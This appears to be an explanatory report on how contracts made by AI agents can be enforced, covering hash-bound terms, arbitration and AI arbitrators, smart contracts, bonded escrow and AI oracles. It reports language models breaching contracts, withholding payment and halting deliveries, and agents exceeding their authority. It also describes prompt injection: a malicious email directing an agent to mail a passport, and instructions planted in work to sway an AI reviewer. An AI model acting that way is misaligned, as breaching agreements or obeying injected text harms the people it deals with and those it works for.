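The strength of the proof depends on how firmly the hash is tied to the payment. Legal Context Protocol's *On-Chain Binding Patterns* describes several methods. The strongest puts the hash on a public blockchain alongside the payment, so an outsider can find it without asking either party. In the weakest, the seller records in its own database which hash belongs to which payment. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* promises confirmation "without either party having to trust the other's records", but the weakest method doesn't provide this. The buyer would still have its receipt, but the seller could call it a forgery unless the seller had signed it.

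Somebody also has to keep the file, because nobody can recover the text from its hash. A company that starts an agent for one order and deletes it afterwards has to store the agent's copy of the file somewhere else.

A seller can require the buyer's agent to sign the hash with a digital key as well as match it, as in the worked example in Legal Context Protocol's Appendix A. The buyer lets its agent sign alone only for amounts below $10,000, so a human reads the terms and approves a $25,000 commitment. The fullest version of the seller's file also specifies a jurisdiction, a contact for complaints and a way to resolve disputes. The sample file specifies the AAA's commercial rules, though the buyer would also accept those of two competitors.

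Some public versions of the hash could help with the seller who leaves 1,000 images out of each of 5,000 orders, because they let anyone list every payment tied to the same terms. If the seller used one standard file for all its orders, a cheated buyer could find the other payments, though not necessarily the other buyers' names. This wouldn't work if the seller wrote a separate file for each order, because each file would have its own hash. A dishonest seller could also add a clause to its standard terms in which buyers give up group claims.

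### What a matching hash leaves open

The protocol does the first of the four jobs of enforcement, proving what the agents agreed. It can also record whom the parties chose to decide a dispute. It doesn't count the files, check the labels, decide who is in breach or collect any money. The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes between agents, rejects the assumption that a valid set of cryptographic proofs means a party has kept its side of the contract. PACT, the draft submitted to the IETF, goes beyond recording the terms by making both sides sign a statement of what each will owe if the work is wrong.

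The hash only partly proves what the parties agreed, because it covers one file. If the seller's agent promised in the chat to deliver by Thursday and the file says Friday, a court still has to decide whether the promise counts. If the file says "correctly labelled" without defining it, the parties can prove that they agreed to the phrase, but not what it means.

An agent can compute a file's hash without understanding the file, so it could verify the terms and still misread the price. It could also accept terms that its principal never allowed it to accept. McCormack says of an agent that hallucinates its own authority: "That's not a problem that LCP is solving at all."

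A signature helps somewhat, but it proves only that someone used the key. In the worked example, the buyer's policy is the evidence of what the agent was allowed to sign, and the buyer keeps that policy in its own records. A buyer who regrets a deal has a reason to produce a stricter policy than the one in force when the agent signed. Four Pillars suggests pairing the protocol with AP2, a Google payment standard in which the user signs in advance for what the agent may buy and how much it may spend. The seller would then have evidence of the agent's limits that the buyer couldn't quietly rewrite. The law described in the previous section still determines what happens when an agent exceeds those limits.

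In *Quoine*, a hash attached to each trade would have made it easy to show whether the exchange's sentence about "aberrant value" was in the terms, but it would not have helped resolve the disagreement over mistake, which divided the judges.

There seems to be no public data on how many sellers have adopted the protocol since June. Four Pillars points out that adopting it costs almost nothing and that it can be embedded in existing payment standards. But sellers don't have to publish their terms, and the protocol helps only in the occasional dispute. OpenAI, Stripe and Coinbase, which lead some of the largest standards for agent payments, were not founding contributors and could build the same function into their own systems.

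### How an award becomes binding

Arbitration leaves the problem of attribution in place, because an arbitrator's power comes entirely from the parties' agreement. Suppose the terms send disputes over the images to an arbitrator. If the buyer argues that its agent never had authority to accept that clause, a court may have to settle the question before the arbitration can go ahead.

If the buyer wins, it has an award, a private decision that the arbitrator can't force the seller to pay. If the seller refuses, the buyer must ask a court to confirm the award, which turns it into a judgment that the buyer can enforce against the seller's bank account. In the United States, the main statute is the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The court doesn't rehear the dispute. It can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties gave,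 as law professor David Horton explains in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

Arbitration has its biggest advantage over a lawsuit when the parties are in different countries. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards, with limited exceptions. The United States and Vietnam are both members, so the buyer in Ohio would have a much better chance of enforcing an award against its Vietnamese seller than of enforcing an American court judgment. The buyer would still need to know who the seller is and where it keeps its money.

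Arbitration, at least in its usual form, is also too expensive for the labelling order. According to the American Arbitration Association's *2025 AAA Annual Report*, businesses filed almost 12,000 cases against other businesses that year, with claims totalling $21.4 billion, or about $1.8 million per case. The hypothetical manufacturer's agent made roughly that many deals in a weekend. Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* says that resolving disputes afterwards is "uneconomic" for large numbers of low-value deals, and suggests checking the work before the payment settles instead.

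### The Agentic Dispute Protocol

One way to reduce the cost of arbitration is to let agents handle the paperwork. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) proposes a standard set of messages for this. The buyer's agent would file a claim with a dispute service and attach the contract and its evidence. The service would notify the seller's agent, which would have to respond by a deadline or risk losing by default. Both agents could then submit more evidence, each item with a hash, a timestamp and a signature. A panel of humans, AI systems or both would decide the case and sign an award in two formats, one for software and one for people. In the paper's sample case, two AI judges and one human decide a $5,000 claim over a service that responded too slowly.

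Kotecha promises awards that are "cryptographically signed and legally binding", but leaves legal procedure and enforcement outside the draft. The signature shows who issued the award, but whether the award binds anyone still depends on the parties' agreement and the courts. Similarly, the hashes show that nobody altered a log after submitting it, but not that the log was accurate. A court could also refuse to enforce a default decision if the seller never learned of the case, for example because the notice went to an agent it had deleted. The draft expired in April 2026. Kotecha's company, Consulate, offers a dispute service based on it.

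### AI arbitrators

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) already uses AI to draft decisions. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) described the AAA's AI Arbitrator as the first tool that a major arbitral institution has deployed to generate awards. It handles construction disputes between two parties that need no witnesses. The parties submit their documents and correct the AI's summary of the case, the AI recommends an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the recommendation and issues the final decision. The AAA told Bloomberg that this shortens a case from 60–75 days to 30–45. Its *AI Arbitrator* page gives a smaller time saving, 20–25%, along with 35–45% lower costs. The AAA is working on expanding the tool to commercial disputes. KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026) cautions that the tool cannot yet take cases that depend on a witness's credibility, and that courts have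 hardly tested awards made with this much help from AI.

In some ways the labelling order would suit such a tool better than a building dispute does. All the evidence is digital, and an AI system could check 400 labels for very little money. But a human still has to review the result, and even a short review could cost more than the order is worth. Removing the human would make arbitration affordable for a $100 deal, but lawyers doubt that the law allows it.

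Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, sees arguments on both sides. The Federal Arbitration Act tells courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms, so perhaps courts should hold two companies to a machine's decision if they agreed to accept it. But Congress didn't have machines in mind when it passed the Act in 1925, and Schmitz considers it questionable whether a court would enforce a decision that no human had signed off on. The first case to raise the issue was *LaPaglia v. Valve*, in which a man accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute. A federal court in California dismissed the case in December 2025 without settling the issue. It found that it lacked jurisdiction, partly because less than $75,000 was at stake.

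California's SB 574 has since become law, on September 30, 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026). In July the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as generally prohibiting arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and listed the AAA as an opponent. Reed Smith read an early version as ruling out the AI Arbitrator in California-based cases (*California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators*, 2026). The AAA could reply that its human arbitrators make the decisions, so whether the law bars the AI Arbitrator depends largely on whether recommending an award counts as part of deciding. Horton thinks a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the federal act, which overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration's basic features.

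These doubts matter most when the winner needs a court's help to collect. If a program already holds the $100 and pays it out according to an AI judge's decision, the buyer can get its money back without asking a court to confirm the decision.

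## Smart contracts that carry out the deal in code

The winner of a court judgment or arbitration award may still have to collect the money. A smart contract takes the money up front, and its code determines who gets it. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that the smart contract is "the only mechanism for enforcement" because nobody can shame an agent into keeping its word, imprison it or meaningfully fine it.

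The other side can still sue the company behind the agent, so the conclusion doesn't follow, although the premise is right. Xu partly concedes this by recommending that human sponsors carry the liability at first, with insurance and deposits gradually taking over. A stronger argument for code is that it costs less. A program that already holds the money can settle even a $10 shortfall without a lawyer or the seller's name. Xu also notes that card processors charge about 30 cents plus a percentage, which rules out paying a tenth of a cent for one answer from an AI model. Some blockchain networks charge only fractions of a cent.

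### Szabo's vending machine and Grigg's contract

The idea of smart contracts is older than blockchains. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, coined the term in 1994, according to Unchained. In 1996 he defined a smart contract as "a set of promises, specified in digital form", along with the protocols through which the parties perform them, as quoted in Right Click Save's *are smart contracts real contracts*.

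Szabo's favourite example was the vending machine. Lord Denning had considered who was making the offer when a ticket machine sold a ticket, but Szabo was more interested in the lock. A vending machine releases the product only after it has the coins, and it protects both from thieves as long as breaking in costs more than the till holds. *Formalizing and Securing Relationships on Public Networks* (Szabo, 1997) proposes extending this to any property that a computer controls. If someone who bought a car on credit stopped paying, the car's digital lock could return control to the bank. Szabo noted that the program would need an exception to stop this from happening while the car was doing 75 mph on the freeway.

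Ian Grigg's Ricardian contract, the model for ClawBank and Shodai's logo deal, dates from the same period and was part of a payment system called Ricardo. Unlike Szabo, who wanted software to perform the agreement, Grigg wanted to keep the software's data tied to prose that a court could read.

Both ideas faced the practical problem in the 1990s of whose computer would run the program. If it ran on the seller's computer, the buyer would have to trust the seller not to tamper with the program.

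### How a blockchain runs a program

*The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* describes a blockchain as a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with no central authority. Users sign transactions with digital keys, and the computers group these into blocks. Each block contains the hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry would change every later hash, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. On networks such as Ethereum, the ledger can also store programs that have their own balances. When someone sends a program a transaction, every computer runs the same code on the same inputs and gets the same result. No company can take the program's money or stop a payment unless the program's code or the rules of the token it holds allow this. But the program can use only what is on the ledger or what people send it, and it runs only when someone sends it a transaction.

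### The labelling order in code

The order for 10,000 labelled images could work like this:

1. **Deposit.** The buyer's agent sends $100 to the program in a stablecoin, a token that its issuer promises to redeem for dollars. Both agents have read the code, and neither can now withdraw the money at will.
2. **Condition.** The code pays the seller if, by Friday, it receives the key to a file of 10,000 images, each with a label from an agreed list. Otherwise, the buyer can reclaim the $100.
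3. **Proof.** The seller's agent sends the buyer's agent the file in encrypted form. Once it arrives, the buyer's agent registers the file's hash with the program. The seller's agent then submits the key, with a cryptographic proof that it opens the registered file and that the contents meet the condition.
4. **Release.** The program checks the proof and pays the seller. The key is now on the public ledger, so the buyer's agent can open the file.

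The encryption matters because a proof that the images exist doesn't show that the buyer has them. A buyer that refuses to register the hash gets its money back but can't open the images. The seller then goes unpaid for work it has done, so the design protects the seller less than the buyer.

A seller with only 9,000 images can't produce the proof. The agents could also agree on a price of a cent per image, and the program would then pay $90 and return $10. This would stop the seller who leaves 1,000 images out of each of 5,000 orders, without any buyer having to notice the pattern or sue.

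Proofs about large files take a lot of computing, which may make them impractical for a $100 order. The agents could use a condition that takes less computing to check, such as the buyer's signature, but then the buyer can keep the seller's payment locked up by refusing to sign.

### What the code can guarantee

If its code is correct, a smart contract can guarantee what happens to the assets it holds, based on conditions it can compute, such as dates, payments on the same ledger, signatures, hashes and mathematical proofs. The seller can verify that the contract holds the $100 before starting work, and the buyer can't spend it elsewhere in the meantime.

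The program can't check whether the labels are right, so a file that labels every photograph "car" would pass the test above. The agents might require the seller to use an AI model known to label accurately. But proving which model produced an output without revealing the model's internal numbers is an open research problem on Xu's list.

A smart contract needs an oracle, a source that reports outside facts, to determine whether a caterer delivered lunch. Both sides then have to trust the oracle.

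The program also can't collect more than it holds. If the bad labels ruin a product and cost the buyer $20,000, the program can return only the $100 and any bond the seller posted, and a seller won't post a $20,000 bond to win a $100 order. To recover the rest, the buyer has to go to court and needs to know whom to sue.

### Stopping a breach before it happens

Getting a deposit back does little to repair the harm if an agent has emailed a passport to a thief. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes preventing such breaches. The agent runs inside a sealed system, the Airlock, and can affect the outside world only through tools that the contract lists, such as one for booking hotels. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is valid.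 Finding a proof can be hard, but the untrusted agent does that work, and the Airlock only has to check the result, which is easy.

In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract caps spending at €2,000, allows the passport to be sent only to the consulate, and requires hotels to be rated at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating twice, gets a 5 both times, and eventually books another hotel rated 8. When a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport to a strange address, the Airlock blocks the transfer. Once the agent proves that the hotels are booked and the visa has been granted, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

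The Airlock detects only that the actions would break the clauses, not the commission or the scam. If the agency's favourite hotel had scored 7, the agent could have booked it instead of a better one. The contract therefore limits the harm from a "shadow principal" but doesn't remove its influence.

What the agent must prove can be written in two lines. Let C(s) mean that the clauses hold in state s, and let D(s, s′) mean that, according to the contract's model of the tool, the action could lead from s to s′. For every state s that fits what the agent can see and satisfies the clauses, it must show that:

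- there is at least one s′ for which D(s, s′) is true, and
- C(s′) is true for every such s′.

With €900 already committed, a booking capped at €1,100 including fees passes, because no outcome exceeds €2,000. A booking capped at €1,150 fails, even if the hotel would probably have charged less. The first line excludes actions that the model doesn't cover, which would otherwise pass automatically because there would be no outcomes to check.

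The main theorem is that once the contract starts, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, whatever the agent requests and whatever proofs it submits. The argument is by induction: the contract starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and each permitted operation preserves them. There are four assumptions, none of them about the agent:

- The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
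- The models of the tools cover everything the tools can actually do.
- The Airlock's own control steps, which start the contract and run between the agent's actions, respect the clauses.
- The Airlock runs as specified.

The second assumption looks the hardest to satisfy. If a hotel adds a fee that the tool's description leaves out, the family can overspend even if every proof is valid. The parties have to trust whoever described the tools instead of trusting the agent. This is still an improvement, because people can review a tool's description once and reuse it with any agent.

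The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will do the work. An agent that sits idle until the 30-day deadline breaks no clause, and the family gets its €300 back but has no trip. For matters of judgement, the parties appoint an "expert", such as an AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true. The proof then shows only that the expert gave the hotel an 8, which doesn't mean the hotel is good. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out the construction only for one agent under one contract, but a busy seller's agent might serve fifty buyers at once.

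Blycha and colleagues propose a similar check, a "legal interlock", which would evaluate an agent's acts against machine-readable legal instruments as the agent acts.

### Experiments with binding contracts

Game theory gives a simple reason to expect unbreakable contracts to help. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. A contract can change this by automatically transferring 2 points from a lone defector to the other player. The defector then ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and if both cooperate, no points are transferred.

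*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022; also known as *Get It in Writing*) tested this idea on agents that learn by trial and error. Groups of two, four or eight agents played five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. One agent could propose payments that depended on what happened in the game, and the others could accept or refuse. The paper proves that self-interested play leads to the best total result if the agents have full information and a rich enough choice of contracts. In the experiments, the agents learned to play this way, but the gains tended to go to whoever proposed the contract. Payments were automatic, so no agent could withhold a payment it had agreed to, and the agents couldn't negotiate in ordinary language.

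*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six language models play four games in which players can cooperate or defect, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each model proposed a contract, all the players voted on the proposals, and they then decided whether to accept the winning contract before playing. The study compared contracts with other ways to encourage cooperation. In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that scored best.

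| Arrangement | Average score | After switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing added | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' wider history | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Reputation, with the player's own record | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator who plays for those who delegate | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Enforceable contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts had the highest average payoff, but much of their lead came from games that included weaker models. Once users had switched away from those models, repeated play did almost as well with no enforcer. Two strangers trading once can't rely on repeated play, however, and in that case the labelling order isn't enough on its own. Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. One version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45.

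The form of the contract can also matter. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares. To enter a square, a player must give up a chip of its colour. Each player starts with almost all its chips in one colour, so on many boards the players need each other's chips. Without a contract, they could promise to supply chips for each other's moves, but they broke 32% of these promises on average.

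In the code version, another AI model turned the players' negotiation into a list of squares and who would pay for each. The payments then happened automatically, and a player that had run out of the promised chips scored zero. Across all boards, joint scores rose from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

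When the contract stayed in ordinary language and the AI judge reread the conversation at each turn, both players finished only 46% of the time. Contracts in code and in ordinary language covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to finish, so the players still had to trade. With ordinary-language contracts they made half as many further trades, often because they wrongly thought the contract already covered what they needed. Poor enforcement by the judge doesn't seem to explain the result. The experiment used mostly older or smaller models, and all but one were run only once per board, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

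Both experiments assume perfect enforcement, and the software running the game always has a full record of what happened. They therefore show how much smart contracts could help if every important fact were on the ledger. Neither tests the case where the seller's work looks complete but is bad.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) removed enforcement in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*. Three recent models negotiated supply contracts, such as for catering, and in separate tests carried out contracts over 11 weeks with a partner that kept its side of the deal. When told only to maximise their own gains, the models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the final payment after all the goods had arrived.

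A smart contract that held that payment from the start could prevent this, provided it received confirmation that the goods had arrived. It would do less to keep suppliers from stopping deliveries. In one game, Claude Opus 5 delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then deliberately stopped. The customer's deposit gives such a supplier no reason to continue, so the supplier would also need to post a bond.

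Telling the models either not to break contracts first or that they would deal with the same partner again cut breaches to between 2.8% and 13.1%. But a buyer can't normally see the instructions given to the seller's agent, and the seller earns more by leaving such instructions out.

About 15% of the negotiated contracts were not expected to leave both sides better off than having no deal, and the models didn't include clauses for things going wrong unless prompted to. A program would enforce these flawed contracts as strictly as any others.

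## Escrow with someone to judge the work

Buyers of translations, logos and market reports, like buyers of image labels, care mainly about quality. A smart contract can't check that, so somebody has to judge it. One answer is to keep the payment in escrow until the buyer accepts the work or a judge decides that the seller has earned it.

Because the money is already in escrow, the buyer can get it back without going to court or knowing who the seller is. The judge doesn't have to be a lawyer. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prices human checking at $12 an hour, the minimum recommended by the research platform Prolific. At that rate, someone could check a sample of 400 labels for less than $7.

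### A bond from each side

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe a scheme of this kind for agents that hand tasks to other agents. All three work at Google DeepMind. The labelling order would run like this:

1. The buyer's agent puts $100 into a smart contract. The seller's agent adds a bond, a deposit that it forfeits if a judge finds it in breach.
2. The seller delivers the images. The program assumes that the work is good and starts a dispute period of, say, three days.
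3. If the buyer does nothing, the program pays the seller and returns the bond.
4. If the buyer objects, it must post a bond of the same size.
5. An automatic check tries to settle the dispute. If it can't, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.
6. The program carries out the ruling, which either releases the money to the seller or makes the seller forfeit its bond.

The buyer's bond makes it expensive to object to good work just to get it for free. Most orders never need a judge, because the program pays unless someone objects.

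The drawback is that silence counts as acceptance. If the buyer discovers the vans labelled "car" only when it trains its software on the images a month later, the dispute period is over. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering the seller's reputation score at that point, but this doesn't refund the buyer, and it doesn't affect a seller that has deleted its agent and started another.

Subcontracting adds a timing problem. If the seller passes half of the images to another agent, the buyer's claim is still against the seller, which must recover its loss under its own contract with the subcontractor. If the dispute period in that contract ends before the buyer's does, the seller could lose the $100 and its bond with no escrow left to claim from.

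*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a larger role for the judge a few months earlier. Its "AI judge" receives the work and the contract's requirements, and returns a pass or fail that the smart contract acts on. It rules on complex work whether or not the buyer objects, so a seller can't profit from a buyer too busy to check.

The paper also proposes that agents post a bond before high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that an agent acted maliciously or negligently, its bond goes to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. A seller that tried hard and failed would presumably go unpaid but keep its bond. Each agent would also need an identity tied to a verified legal owner, so that a buyer whose losses exceed the bond has someone to sue.

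### How large the bond must be

An example with invented numbers shows what the bond has to achieve. Let p be the price, c the cost of doing the work honestly and b the seller's bond. A cheating seller sends worthless files, which cost nothing to make. The scheme rejects worthless files with probability q and wrongly rejects honest work with probability f. A seller whose work is rejected loses both the price and the bond.

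On average, an honest seller makes p − c − f(p + b), and a cheating seller makes p − q(p + b). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

(q − f)(p + b) ≥ c.

Suppose the price is $100 and honest work costs $80.

| Chance of catching a cheat (q) | Chance of condemning honest work (f) | Smallest bond that works | Honest seller's average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | $60 | $20 |
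| 0.2 | 0 | $300 | $20 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $100 | $0 |

If the scheme catches only one cheat in five, the seller has to deposit three times the price of the job. A seller with 5,000 open orders at $100 each would have $1.5 million locked up. An honest small company might not have that much money to set aside, though a large one might.

In the last row, the bond deters cheating but the honest seller only breaks even, so it has no reason to take the job. With a larger bond, the honest seller would lose money on average, because it risks losing the bond too. A bond can deter cheating and still leave an honest seller a profit only if f/q is smaller than the seller's profit margin, (p − c)/p. The margin here is 20%, so the chance of catching a cheat must be more than five times the chance of condemning an honest seller. If competition among agents cuts the margin to 5%, the ratio must be more than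 twenty.

### What it takes to object

The scheme catches a cheat only if the buyer checks the work, objects, and convinces the judge. If a check costs $7 and recovers $100 when it finds cheating, the buyer should check only if they think the chance of cheating is above 7%. So when almost all sellers are honest, buyers stop checking, and cheating becomes profitable again. Cheaper checks by AI would reduce this problem but not remove it.

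The matching bond also discourages honest buyers from objecting. Suppose a buyer that wins gets back only the price and its own bond. With a $60 bond, objecting to worthless work makes sense only if the buyer has more than a 37.5% chance of winning. With a $300 bond, it needs more than a 75% chance. A large bond meant to deter a seller who is rarely caught can therefore make that seller even less likely to be caught. Giving the seller's bond to the winning buyer would encourage genuine objections, but also false ones.

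The best evidence on how this works at scale comes from Polymarket, where people bet cryptocurrency on real events. Most of its markets use an oracle called UMA to report who won each bet. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, and the outcome stands unless someone else stakes the same amount to challenge it. A first challenge usually restarts the process. If someone challenges the new proposal too, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency token vote on the outcome.

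*Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reconstructs this process from blockchain records that run to late 2025. There were 159,447 proposals and 1,604 challenges, or about one challenge per 100 proposals. Unchallenged proposals typically settled within ten minutes of the end of the dispute period. After a second challenge, the median wait was between 2.8 and 3.7 days, depending on the software version, while the courts in *Quoine* took years.

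On Polymarket's newest system, the first proposal matched the final result more than 99.7% of the time in the autumn of 2025. That is weak evidence of accuracy on its own, because an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the final result. The figure is more credible because many bettors on the losing side have money at stake and can look up the news, so they have reason to challenge a wrong proposal, whereas in the labelling order only the buyer has a reason to open the files.

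UMA's $750 bond would also be far too large for a $100 order. Assuming again that a winner gets back only the bond and the payment, the buyer would have to be more than 88% sure of winning for a dispute to be worth the risk.

### When token holders decide

Anyone who owns and stakes UMA's token can vote, and votes count in proportion to holdings. According to Liu and colleagues, an answer needs 65% to win, and the system treats the winning answer as correct. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, notes that a voter in such a system gains by agreeing with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Usually this makes no difference, because the truth is the obvious answer to agree on. But if a large holder visibly backs a wrong answer early, others may be afraid to vote against it. When the survey appeared, five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes, and thirteen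 controlled enough to pass any answer.

In March 2025, Polymarket users traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No qualifying agreement existed, but somebody proposed "yes" as the answer. Others challenged it, and the token holders voted to uphold it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* relays a report that one holder cast 5 million tokens from three wallets, roughly a quarter of the votes. If so, that holder was still far short of the 65% needed, so many others must have voted the same way, perhaps because they expected "yes" to win.

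Polymarket admitted that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. People who correctly bet on "no" bore the loss.

Voters may have money on the outcome. Liu and colleagues compared what an attacker could gain from a false result with the value of the tokens needed to control the vote, using the amount bet on each market as a rough measure of the gain. The gain was larger in 24 of 3,029 challenged markets. An attacker who won such a vote would face no penalty for voting wrongly, because the system would record the false answer as the right one. A single $100 labelling order is safe from this attack because the tokens would cost millions of dollars, but a seller with thousands of disputes before the same jury would have more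 to gain.

Most UMA votes are much more routine than this. In 54% of the 3,323 past votes that the same paper classified, voters found that someone had proposed an answer too early. A jury of token holders seems good enough for questions like that.

It did less well with another Polymarket question, which asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some bettors called this a suit, while others said that it had no tie or that the pieces didn't match. Hours before the decision, 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* reported that more than $160 million depended on the definition.

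The token holders decided on "no". Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) report in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that angry traders alleged a few large holders had too much power, and that UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied any manipulation. By August, a backlash was growing against outcomes that anonymous traders settled in an online chatroom, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025).

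The two disputes need different remedies. A more honest or better-informed judge would have answered the question about minerals correctly. The question about the suit may have had no right answer, because nobody had defined "suit". The same problem can lead to disputes when a labelling contract doesn't say whether a van is a car, or when a design contract only requires a logo to be "professional".

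### When the contract receives false facts

An oracle can also fail without any misjudgment if a thief sends the smart contract a false report that it accepts as genuine. Ostium, an exchange for bets on price movements, lost $23.75 million this way on July 15, 2026. According to the company's account, summarised in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), someone gained access to Ostium's computers outside the blockchain, submitted false bitcoin prices and collected profits on trades that had not made any. The company found no evidence of a flaw in the smart contracts, which apparently processed the prices they received as programmed.

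The losses fell on outside investors, whose pooled money paid the winning traders. The traders' own deposits were untouched, and Ostium's monitoring stopped further withdrawals. Trading resumed on July 23. A week later, the company was still finalising a recovery plan for the investors.

Hydration, a blockchain for lending and trading, lost about $2.23 million in a similar way (White, *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, December 3, 2026). A forged price update valued a small amount of collateral at billions of dollars, and the attacker borrowed against it. Hydration paused the whole network and offered the attacker 10% of the money to return the rest. Neither incident involved judging work, but an escrow program also acts on a message from outside, and it can't tell a real verdict from a convincing fake. If one judge serves 5,000 labelling orders, anyone who can forge its verdicts could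 redirect half a million dollars in payments, plus the bonds.

Oracles can fail even when they report prices, which are among the easiest facts to report because anyone can compare them across several markets. Lending and trading programs lost more than $400 million in 41 attacks on their oracles in 2022, according to figures quoted in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026). Sometimes the oracle reports the market price accurately, but a trader has distorted the market itself, as happened at Mango Markets that year.

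### How often AI judges are wrong

Kota tested how well AI models work as oracles. Three models received the same search results and settled 1,189 past questions from Kalshi, a regulated prediction market, and their answers were checked against Kalshi's official results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a confidence-weighted vote among the three was right 83.4% of the time.

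Debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, below that of any of the models alone. The models could read each other's reasoning and change their answers, and some switched from correct answers to wrong ones that others had stated confidently. Kota connects this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give in to social pressure, which an earlier study found in 58% of cases across several leading models.

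Accuracy also varied with the subject. It was above 92% for sports and financial questions but below 67% for questions about companies and cryptocurrencies. Earlier tests that Kota cites found a similar pattern. A system from Chainlink Labs answered 99.7% of sports questions correctly, but only 84–85% of those on politics and cryptocurrency. UMA's own AI system was right about 90% of the time and cost half a cent per question.

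Adding judges helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. If three judges were each right 82% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 91% of the time. Shared mistakes could also hide poor work, because if the seller's agent mistakes a van for a car, a judge built on a similar model may well do the same.

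Wen and colleagues asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions, using only information available before the token holders voted. The models' answers matched the vote in 71% to 90% of cases. These figures measure agreement with the token holders, not accuracy, so repeating their mistake about the mineral deal would have counted as a correct answer. Each model answered every question three times. Qwen Max gave the same answer each time on 96% of the questions, but GPT-4o did so on only 64%. Whether a seller judged by GPT-4o was paid could therefore depend on which run counted.

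The models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. The studies also tested the models on public events rather than on the quality of paid work. Labels may be easier to judge than company news, and logos may be harder.

Judging paid work carries a risk that judging news questions mostly doesn't, because the seller produces what the judge reads. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a dishonest worker might plant instructions in its output to manipulate an AI reviewer. For example, an AI model might obey a caption asking for full marks, which a human would dismiss. *Distributional AGI Safety* says that AI judges must be hardened against such manipulation, come from independent bodies and pass strict performance tests.

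To apply Kota's error rates to the bond illustration, suppose an AI judge rules on every $100 order and is equally accurate on good and bad work. At 82.4% accuracy, a bond of about $23 would deter cheating, but honest sellers would lose an average of $1.69 per order, which would drive them out of the market. At 83.4%, they would make an average of only 17 cents per order.

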